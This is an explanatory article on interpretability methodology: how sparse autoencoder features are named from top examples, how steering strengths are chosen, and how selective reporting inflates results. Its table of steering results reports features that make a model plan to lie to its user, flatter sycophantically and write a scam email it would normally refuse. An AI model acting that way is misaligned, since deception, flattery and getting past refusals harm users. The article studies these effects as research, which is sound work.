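# Choosing Which Features to Study and How Strongly to Change Them: Highest-Activating Examples and Cherry-Picking in Interpretability

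## How features are found, named and changed

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes to produce its output. In language models, researchers often study features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that they treat as single units of meaning. A researcher reads the texts on which a feature is strongest, gives it a name such as "transit infrastructure", then turns it up or down and observes how the model's writing changes.

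One model can yield millions of features, a researcher can turn each of them up by any amount, and the output usually varies from run to run. A paper has room for only a few results, and the choice of which to show can make an explanation look better supported than it is. Researchers are cherry-picking when they show favourable cases without saying how many they tried or how they chose which to show, whether or not they mean to mislead.

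### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, and the final vector determines the next-token probabilities. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models covered in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries.

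A single entry of the vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, work from the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions, meaning patterns across all the entries at once, and that it fits in more concepts than there are entries by using directions that are almost perpendicular. To recover the directions they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector h into a list of feature activations a:

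a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from that list:

ĥ = b_dec + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_F v_F

The activation aᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present at a token, vᵢ is that feature's direction, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. The function σ sets most activations to exactly zero and prevents any from being negative. Training adjusts the matrix W_enc, the offsets b_enc and b_dec, and the directions vᵢ to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Templeton and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of aᵢ‖vᵢ‖, which pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations but did not capture h completely.

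The number i is the feature index. Templeton and colleagues write 1M/3 for feature 3 in their one-million-feature SAE. The numbering is arbitrary because the terms in a sum can go in any order, so a retrained SAE can hold the same directions under different numbers. Often the directions themselves also differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the small model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features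 were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a different model. Identifying a feature therefore requires the model, the layer and the particular SAE as well as the index.

### The usual recipe

Most researchers who want to steer a model choose features by the input texts that activate them most, according to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The procedure runs roughly like this:

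1. Run a dataset through the model and the SAE, and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. Take one feature and rank the passages by how strongly they activate it.
3. Read the top twenty or so, decide what they have in common, and name the feature after it.
4. Note the feature's maximum activation, the largest value anywhere in the dataset.
5. Steer the model, which means changing its activations along the feature while it runs, and try several multiples of the maximum.
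6. Read the outputs and print some of them.

In the best-known example of this method, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation.

A feature is inactive on almost every token, so Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as the default and activity as the thing to explain. They start with the highest-activating examples because they take these to be the most extreme instances of whatever the feature represents. They also drew random passages from evenly spaced activation bands between zero and the maximum, and the features' names fit these passages less well. For example, the top examples for feature 1M/3 concern bridges, tunnels and train lines, but the feature also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

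The dataset also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used text from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections, and warns that this dataset may show chat-related features poorly because it contained none of the chat transcripts used in Claude's later training. For large dictionaries, another language model usually does the reading in step 3. It receives the strongly activating passages and writes a one-line description.

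Steps 5 and 6 are there because the first four cannot establish what a feature does. A feature might respond reliably to some topic and yet not influence the output.

### Adding and clamping

The simpler way to steer is to add a fixed amount of the feature's direction v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The change is the same whether or not the feature was already active.

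Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split h into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, replace aᵢ by c inside the reconstruction, leave the error alone, and let the model continue from the result. Everything except one term cancels, so the change comes to

h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)vᵢ

If a feature is inactive on a token, clamping it to c is the same as adding c times its direction. If the feature is already active, clamping adds less of the direction, and if its activation exceeds c, clamping subtracts some. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, also includes a variant that avoids this subtraction by clamping only when the activation is below c.

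Implementations differ in details that a formula alone does not show. Arad and colleagues pass the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model and discard the error term, so the model receives a slightly different vector even when no feature is changed. Templeton and colleagues steer at every token position, including those in the prompt, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes steering only during generation.

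### Units of strength

"Strength 5" means nothing until the unit is known, and at least five are in use.

- Multiples of the feature's maximum activation in a dataset. Templeton and colleagues usually tried values from −10 to 10. They found that interesting results typically required going beyond the observed range, and that something like 100 times the maximum made the model repeat a single token indefinitely. The unit inherits whatever dataset supplied the maximum: *AxBench* takes it from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, for one method and from its own evaluation data for others.
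- Multiples of the strongest activation on the present prompt. Arad and colleagues run the prompt once, record the largest activation of any feature, and add a multiple s of that value to the feature they are steering. The same s is then a different push on a different prompt.
- A raw coefficient, the plain α in h + αv. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses α = 5 throughout. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) calls raw units the convention and objects that they do not carry over between models.
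- A fraction of the residual stream's norm, that is, of the length of the vector h. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) the fraction runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and refers to the vector at the current token. Other groups use a typical length averaged over many prompts.
- Standard deviations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for getting more truthful answers, shifts activations by α times their usual spread along the chosen direction.

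Raw coefficients are not directly comparable across models because the typical length of h varies. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that its average length at the layers they steered was about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. They therefore swept coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10, respectively. A coefficient of 10 is a sizeable push in the Llama model but has almost no effect in the Qwen model. Converting between units requires measurements like these, and the Eiffel Tower replication, discussed later, provides some.

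Scaling by the norm does not make features equally responsive, however. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a feature whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary needed a much smaller coefficient than an isolated feature to reach the same threshold of refusals. No single strength is fair for every feature, so researchers have a legitimate reason to tune it.

### Where selection enters

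The recipe leaves four things to choose: the feature, the strength, the prompt and the printed sample.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) selected features very heavily but reported how they did it. They wanted to know why GPT-4o, after training on narrowly bad advice, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. From an SAE with 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after the bad training. They steered with each at a strength of 0.4 (in units of the typical activation size at that layer) and kept the 40 that produced the most malicious answers. For each of the 40, they then tried fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and took the highest at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent. Ten features survived, and most of the later analysis is about those ten. Readers can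 count the settings tried, 1,000 in the first sweep and 600 in the second, and can see that strength was set by a written rule rather than by looking for the best quotation.

The effect of changing a feature can depend on the exact prompt. Templeton and colleagues clamped a "code error" feature to −5 times its maximum on a prompt containing a bug, and the model continued as if the bug were absent. When they added one more Python input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They report this second, more impressive result and call it "somewhat delicate" because it depended on the details of the prompt.

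Choosing which output to print is the last step and the hardest for an outsider to check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Qwen feature that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples. At a coefficient of +500, the share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and a musing, philosophical voice appeared instead. They quote one fluent output but report that it represents a minority. Only 12 of the 96 outputs at that setting passed their check for varied, unrepetitive wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. If they had printed only the quotation, a reader would have assumed that all 96 answers were like it. The standard automatic detector for broken text would not have corrected that impression, because it flagged none of the 96.

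### Existence claims and general claims

How much the choice of examples matters depends on the claim. One good example is enough to show that a kind of feature exists, but a claim about features in general needs a sample that represents the whole dictionary. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes the same distinction in his guide *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He asks authors who show qualitative examples to say how heavily they picked them, and ideally to add some chosen at random, but says one example is enough for an existence proof "if it's a trustworthy result".

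The main defence of chosen examples is that they are a good way to find a particular feature or to show that interpretable features exist. Nobody looking for a feature about code errors should have to start from a random draw of 34 million. Templeton and colleagues say of their first four features, "Our goal is just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist", and for the broader claim they compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests features more generally. It draws 300 active features at random from each SAE, keeps those with a valid description, steers each on three prompts and reports how often steering worked. It is a mistake, for a reader or in an abstract, to take four good examples as evidence about the millions of other features.

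Nanda's condition about trustworthiness also matters more than it seems to. A chosen example proves existence only if the effect is real, and a long enough search will turn up impressive outputs that mean nothing.

### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose that a striking output turns up by chance, on any one try, with probability p. If the tries are independent, the probability that all m of them fail is (1 − p)^m, so the probability of at least one striking output is

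1 − (1 − p)^m

A researcher who tries 20 features at 5 strengths, with 10 samples for each combination, generates m = 1,000 outputs, which is an ordinary afternoon's exploration. If the chance p that any one output is striking is 0.5%, the researcher has about a 99% chance of finding at least one striking output and should expect five. With a single batch of ten samples, the chance would be about 5%. For it to be that low over 1,000 samples, p would have to be roughly one in 20,000. A striking output looks the same in print in each case, so a reader who does not know m cannot tell how surprising it is.

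In practice, tries are not independent, because ten samples from one prompt share that prompt, and neighbouring strengths of one feature tend to produce related text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen allow for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs when they compute their margins of error. For the 87.5% disclaimer rate, which comes from 8 prompts with 12 samples each, this widens the 95% interval from 79–93% to 77–97%.

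Across the whole search, this kind of dependence makes a lucky find rarer but far more persuasive. In the extreme case, all 50 outputs for a given feature are alike, either all striking or all dull. There are then only 20 separate tries, and the chance of a find drops from 99% to about 10%, although the average number of striking outputs per search is still five. A researcher who gets lucky now has 50 striking outputs spread over five strengths, which look like overwhelming confirmation even though they all result from a single accident.

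The chance p that a single try succeeds by luck also depends on the steering strength and on when success is defined. Strong steering produces odd text more often than weak steering does, and deciding what counts as striking only after reading the outputs in effect raises p for every try. The easiest protection is to choose the feature, the strength and the definition of success first, and then generate new outputs from new prompts. If p is 0.5%, two or more successes in ten independent new tries would happen by luck only about once in 900 attempts.

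## The BERT neuron whose top examples changed with the dataset

Researchers usually name a feature after its top examples in one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this practice in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 to turn sentences into vectors for other programs, such as classifiers, to use. They found neurons whose top examples shared an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another, which they called an interpretability illusion.

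### Neuron 221

For each sentence, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's twelfth and final layer computes for a special marker at the start of the sentence. A neuron in their study is one of these 768 entries, and its activation is the number in that entry. They used BERT as released, with no further training.

They ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by how strongly each activated neuron 221. Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears ranked near the top. A natural label for the neuron would be "song titles", or perhaps the phrase "What is the meaning behind".

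They then ranked 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The top sentences all began with a date and were about plans for a football stadium, a pilot in the Battle of Britain and a record contract. None was about what songs mean. In a third dataset, taken from online novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron and no sign that anything was wrong.

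### How often people found a pattern

To learn whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. They picked neurons at random and took the top ten sentences for each from a given dataset. They did the same for random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and drew random sets of ten sentences as a baseline.

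Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as topic or sentence length, counted as a pattern.

| Set of ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
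| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The samples are small, but the gap between top-ranked and random sentences is too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The results for neurons and random directions are indistinguishable. A readable pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the model, since random directions have one just as often. Untrained networks pose a similar problem.

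There is less evidence on how often a pattern held across datasets. After merging labels that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over the four datasets, but they do not report how many neurons kept a single meaning across all of them. Only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons had a set from every dataset. The study shows that labels often change with the dataset but does not give a reliable rate.

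### Why the patterns changed

The top examples changed partly because the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The top ten sentences along any direction lie at the edge of a dataset's points, and that edge is in a different place for each dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that the sentences clustered by dataset. They also trained a linear classifier that could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy.

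The themes differ between datasets because their sentences occupy separate regions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the shared theme within each top ten to local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences at the same edge of a region tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. A direction's top ten sentences can therefore share a clear theme even if moving along that direction does not generally bring more of it.

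They tested this by comparing the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top ten are a group of neighbours, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. That seems too strong, because both overlaps are tiny and the difference was clear in only two of the four datasets taken separately. The result supports local coherence as one contributor.

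Some directions in BERT did keep their meaning across datasets. For each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but fewer than one in ten million would do so by chance. These pairs often involved very common words such as "can", "is" and "she". Most trends appeared in some datasets but not others. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction that is meaningful only within one dataset's region a dataset-level concept.

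They also tested whether a few extreme sentences caused the whole effect. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 different neurons, and the most atypical 1% of questions accounted for 48% of all top examples. The Snoop Dogg question closely resembles the song questions that were top examples for neuron 221, including the nested quotation marks, so the neuron's first label may partly describe the oddest questions on Quora. But the illusion persisted when they removed the most atypical 1% or 10% of questions.

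The last explanation is human error. Some annotators found a pattern in just over half of the sets they saw, while one recorded an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

### The maximum changes too

Bolukbasi and colleagues' result also matters for steering strength, although they did not steer BERT. If M_D is a feature's maximum activation in dataset D, clamping the feature to k times its maximum sets it to k · M_D. Two papers can therefore report the same k but set the feature to different values, because M_D can differ between datasets.

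An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a feature represents ferries, and the model writes normally when the feature's activation is below 60, turns every topic to ferries between 60 and 150, and repeats a single word above 150. Three researchers each measure the feature's maximum activation on different text, then clamp the feature to ten times the maximum they found.

| Dataset (invented) | Maximum activation | Ten times the maximum | Result | Multiple needed to reach 100 |
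|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 4 | 40 | No visible effect | 25 |
| News | 10 | 100 | Writes about ferries | 10 |
| Harbour timetables | 25 | 250 | Repeats one word | 4 |

All three would report a strength of "ten times the maximum" but disagree about whether the feature works. The dataset's size matters as well as its subject, because adding text can never lower the maximum, and a single strange passage among millions can raise it.

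Such differences are common in BERT. For every neuron and every pair of datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the tenth-highest activation in one dataset exceeded the highest in the other. These percentages don't measure the size of the gaps, and many could be small because BERT's neuron activations mostly stay between −1 and 1.

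Image models give a clearer example of a dataset that lacks the relevant concept. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), one SAE feature represented hockey or skating. Its top images in a collection of food photographs included one with a hockey game in the background and another with a character on roller skates. In collections of flowers and pets, its average activation was low and its top images had no clear connection to hockey or skating. The feature's maximum activation on the flower images would therefore be a poor unit for measuring how strongly to change it.

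### Whether SAE features are more stable

BERT's neurons are not SAE features, and researchers adopted SAEs partly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers warn that many such neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the top examples. They therefore sampled text from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation, and one of them scored the bands without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median band of a feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

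Features still became less specific at low activations. One feature for Arabic script was 98% specific when its activation exceeded 5, but only 25% specific when it was barely active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable than the rest. An average that counts every feature equally hides this difference.

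Sampling weaker activations does not replace a second dataset, and the evidence from second datasets is mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a favourable case. Feature 22790 in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B seemed to signal that the model was about to invent a number or a date. The top examples from 10,000 chat samples in the SAE's training corpus suggested the same meaning as those from the original test set, although the chats included clinical dialogues and German telecom notices. Templeton and colleagues found that features from SAEs trained only on text also responded to images of the things they responded to in text, though they call this observation very preliminary. Both results show that a feature can keep its meaning across different kinds of data, but only the images were unfamiliar to the SAE, and neither result comes from a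 random sample of features.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features chosen on one dataset work on others. They looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and selected the most accurate ones on a standard set of questions about short passages. The best features were right about 80% of the time on that set, but their performance on four other datasets varied widely. At one layer, the SAE contained good features for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but the researchers' selection procedure missed them because it used only the first dataset.

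A classifier that uses the whole activation vector may do better under such shifts, though not always. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests this on eight datasets with altered test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built from an SAE's features often transferred worse than logistic regression on the whole vector. In Heindrich and colleagues' tests, full-vector classifiers were also erratic outside their training data, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

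Automatic scoring can cover more features, but the scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe about 250 features per experiment and another score how well each description predicted the feature's activations. They repeated this on Wikipedia, computer code and two general web collections. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. Reliability across datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and scoring method.

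Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may score well on web text and badly on code because it is about something that code lacks. But reliability was just as poor, from −0.08 to 0.35, when they drew new examples from the same dataset. Much of the apparent effect of the dataset could therefore be noise in the scoring, so the low figures are weak evidence that the features themselves changed meaning. They are a better reason to distrust a list of the "most interpretable" features. By most of the scoring methods, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another little or no more than they would by chance.

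Top examples also leave out the texts on which a feature should have activated but did not. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model examples that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. About 6% of the features with convincing labels missed at least half of the texts that their labels would lead a reader to expect them to activate on. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features and those that did not respond reliably to shortened examples.

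*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry similar to the BERT study's separate regions. New kinds of text, such as another language, shift the model's activity towards directions that are covered less well by an SAE dictionary learned from other text. The paper's method rotates and refits the dictionary to the new data while leaving every feature's activation unchanged. A feature's maximum activation therefore stays the same, but its direction moves, so clamping it to ten times that maximum no longer makes the same change to the model.

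## The Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAEs, which had worked on very small language models, would also work on one in commercial use. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Anthropic published the results on its website on 21 May 2024 and posted them as a preprint in May 2026.

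The researchers called a feature dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest still had about 12 million live features, far too many to examine one by one, so the researchers needed ways to search them.

### Searching millions of features

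In the simplest search, the researcher gives the model one short text about a concept and looks at which features are most active on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active was the Golden Gate Bridge feature that became famous. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A language model wrote one-line descriptions of the features, which made such lists quick to skim.

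The top features for a single prompt often respond to punctuation or other details of the wording. Templeton and colleagues therefore used sets of prompts, keeping features active on all the positive examples and discarding those also active on negative ones. This mattered most for images, because some features respond to almost any picture. After they removed features active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first for a photograph of the bridge. In one case, they also trained a linear classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code to find a feature that separated the two.

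The researchers also looked at the neighbours of known features, meaning features whose directions make a small angle with the known one. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio (a park beside the bridge) were near the bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away.

The last method, attribution, estimates a feature's effect on the output. It requires a choice of two possible next tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany". Let L be the difference between their logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Removing feature i from the residual stream h at some token takes away aᵢvᵢ, its activation times its direction. If L changes roughly linearly over that distance, then

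L(h) − L(h − aᵢvᵢ) ≈ aᵢ (vᵢ · ∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. A feature can be very active and still get an attribution near zero, because its direction may have nothing to do with the choice between the two tokens. One gradient calculation gives the attribution of every feature, whereas measuring the true effects means running the model again for each feature removed.

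Each of these methods returns the feature that best matches something the researcher already had in mind, so the selected features will usually have clearer meanings than a typical feature.

### The printed strengths

Templeton and colleagues reported steering results for about a dozen features. They expressed each steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation in the SAE's training data.

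| Feature | Strength | Printed result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3 | It invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | It gives the output that faulty code would have had without the bug |
| Addition | 5 | It treats a function that multiplies as one that adds |
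| Unsafe code | 5 | It writes a buffer overflow |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | It completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" and discusses the stereotype |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It lavishes praise on a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | It plans to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | It writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
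| Hatred and slurs | 20 | It alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | It reveals a word it had claimed to forget |
| AI assistant | −2 | It calls itself a person |

The positive strengths span a factor of ten. The appendix on steering gives no rule for choosing among them, only the observation that the strength needed to elicit interesting behaviour varies by feature. The researchers used a strength of 20 for the slurs feature, which is outside their usual range of −10 to 10. They do not report how many strengths or samples they tried for each example, so readers cannot calculate how much repeated tries raised the chance of finding the examples in the table.

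In the appendix, Templeton and colleagues suggest a reason why the strengths are so high. In ordinary text, a feature is usually active together with several related features, whereas steering raises it alone. They suspect that it has to be raised further to make up for the absence of the others. This is plausible, and raising a whole group of related features within their usual ranges could test it, but they report no such test. Negative strengths such as −5 need a different explanation, because the SAE never gives a feature an activation below zero on any text.

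The same appendix compares features with a steering method that takes less compute. The researchers took the average residual stream on one or two texts that contain a concept, subtracted the average on texts that do not, and used the difference as a direction. They tuned its strength by hand to the nearest 0.1, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output became nonsense. The direction worked about as well as the feature in two of seven cases and failed in the other five.

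However, Templeton and colleagues had picked those seven cases because steering with the feature had succeeded. Suppose each method works for half of all concepts, independently of the other. Among seven concepts chosen because features work, the alternative to features would succeed on 3.5 on average, and on two or fewer about 23% of the time. A score of seven to two is therefore quite compatible with the two methods being equally good. A fair test would choose the concepts first and then try both methods on all of them. Templeton and colleagues call the comparison qualitative and expect that the alternative might match or beat features if it had more examples.

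Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced that the public could try a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. The model stayed online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

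Users of the demonstration chose their own prompts and saw every response, so Anthropic could not select which examples they saw. They could check within minutes whether the paper's bridge example was a fluke. But the demonstration covered only one feature, the announcement does not include the strength, and Anthropic did not publish how often the bridge came up. Researchers who later tried to reproduce the effect with an Eiffel Tower feature had to search for a working strength themselves.

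Anthropic called the steering "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This describes the intervention fairly, since it moves the residual stream along a single direction. The effect on behaviour was much less precise, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most queries, even when it was irrelevant.

### What the bridge feature responds to

To check their names for four features, including the bridge and transit infrastructure, Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 activations of each from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, scored how well the name fitted the text around each one:

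- 0: the name is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or far from the activating token.
- 2: it relates loosely to the activating text, or to what is near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

The strong activations all got high scores, and for the bridge feature, nearly all of them were on references to the bridge itself. Scores fell as activation weakened, and the weaker examples included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

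The researchers suggest that the decline might occur because the model uses a weak activation to represent low confidence or a related idea, because the SAE separated the features imperfectly, or because the name is slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low levels. They chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, which makes automatic scoring more reliable, and they say that the four do not represent the dictionary as a whole. These features should have been among the easiest to name, so the decline is more informative than it would be in a random sample.

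Two weeks later, the SAE researcher Robert Aizi used the same graphs in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) to argue that the feature names were misleading. He compared naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". At its median activation, he pointed out, the bridge feature got a score of 0, "irrelevant". The name fit only at very high activations, which he estimated by eye to be less than 10% of the total.

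Aizi also objected that the paper's feature browser takes its weaker examples from activation bands of equal width. If most activations are weak, the upper bands contain very few activations but get as much space on the page as the lower ones. He suggested printing each band's share of all activations, or using deciles, which divide the activations into ten groups of equal size.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 10 and is active on 10,000 tokens, with its activations distributed as follows.

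| Activation (invented) | Number of tokens | Share that the name fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 6,000 | 5% |
| 1–2 | 2,400 | 20% |
| 2–3 | 960 | 60% |
| 3–4 | 384 | 100% |
| 4–5 | 154 | 100% |
| 5–10 (five bands) | 102 | 100% |

A browser that shows two passages from each of the ten bands will draw half of its examples from above 5, where only 1% of the activations lie. The name will seem to fit about 79% of the time, although it fits only 20% of all 10,000 tokens. If the browser instead showed two passages from each decile of the activations, twelve of the twenty would come from the lowest band, and a reader would probably want a different name.

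The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. In Aizi's example, shutting down an AI system whenever its code error feature is active would cause many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses some real errors. In the invented example, 80% of alarms are false if any activation triggers one. Requiring an activation of at least 3 eliminates the false alarms but misses 68% of the passages that fit the feature's name.

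Steering does not have this problem, because the researcher sets the activation and can choose a level at which the feature's name fits. The bridge feature could detect bridges poorly and still make the model talk about them. Aizi accepted that the paper and Golden Gate Claude had shown what the feature meant at very high activations.

### How much weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected very weak activations to mean little and argued that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

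One of Aizi's former co-authors made a similar point in the comments on his post. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so a fair measure would weight each activation by its size. With this weighting, the name fits 43% of the total activation in the invented example, about halfway between counting every token equally and treating the name as a good one. The co-author added that weak activations still matter and could be part of computations that nobody understands.

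The replies are right about any single token, because a feature adds its activation times its direction to the residual stream. They are less convincing about the feature as a whole, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. In the invented example, activations below 3 make up 77% of the total. The real bridge feature may have a different distribution, which Anthropic published only as a graph.

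Earlier work on smaller models had also found mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested descriptions based on top examples, using either random activations alone or a mixture of top and random ones. Scores were significantly lower on random activations alone, so including the top ones had made the descriptions look more accurate. Even on random activations alone, SAE features consistently scored better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. A name taken from top examples therefore has some value, but it tends to overstate how well anyone understands the feature.

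Specificity also does not measure the opposite error, when a text about the bridge does not activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues said they found this error hard to measure rigorously. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language tested. Aizi proposed searching a large collection of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence. Tian and colleagues later measured this kind of error for other SAEs.

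### Seven of 22 features

The paper's appendix lists features that might be relevant to safety, with short descriptions mostly written by Claude. Aizi looked for counterparts to the 22 features from the one-million-feature SAE among those listed from the 34-million-feature SAE, and found seven. He concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether a particular important feature turns up might depend on the random seed.

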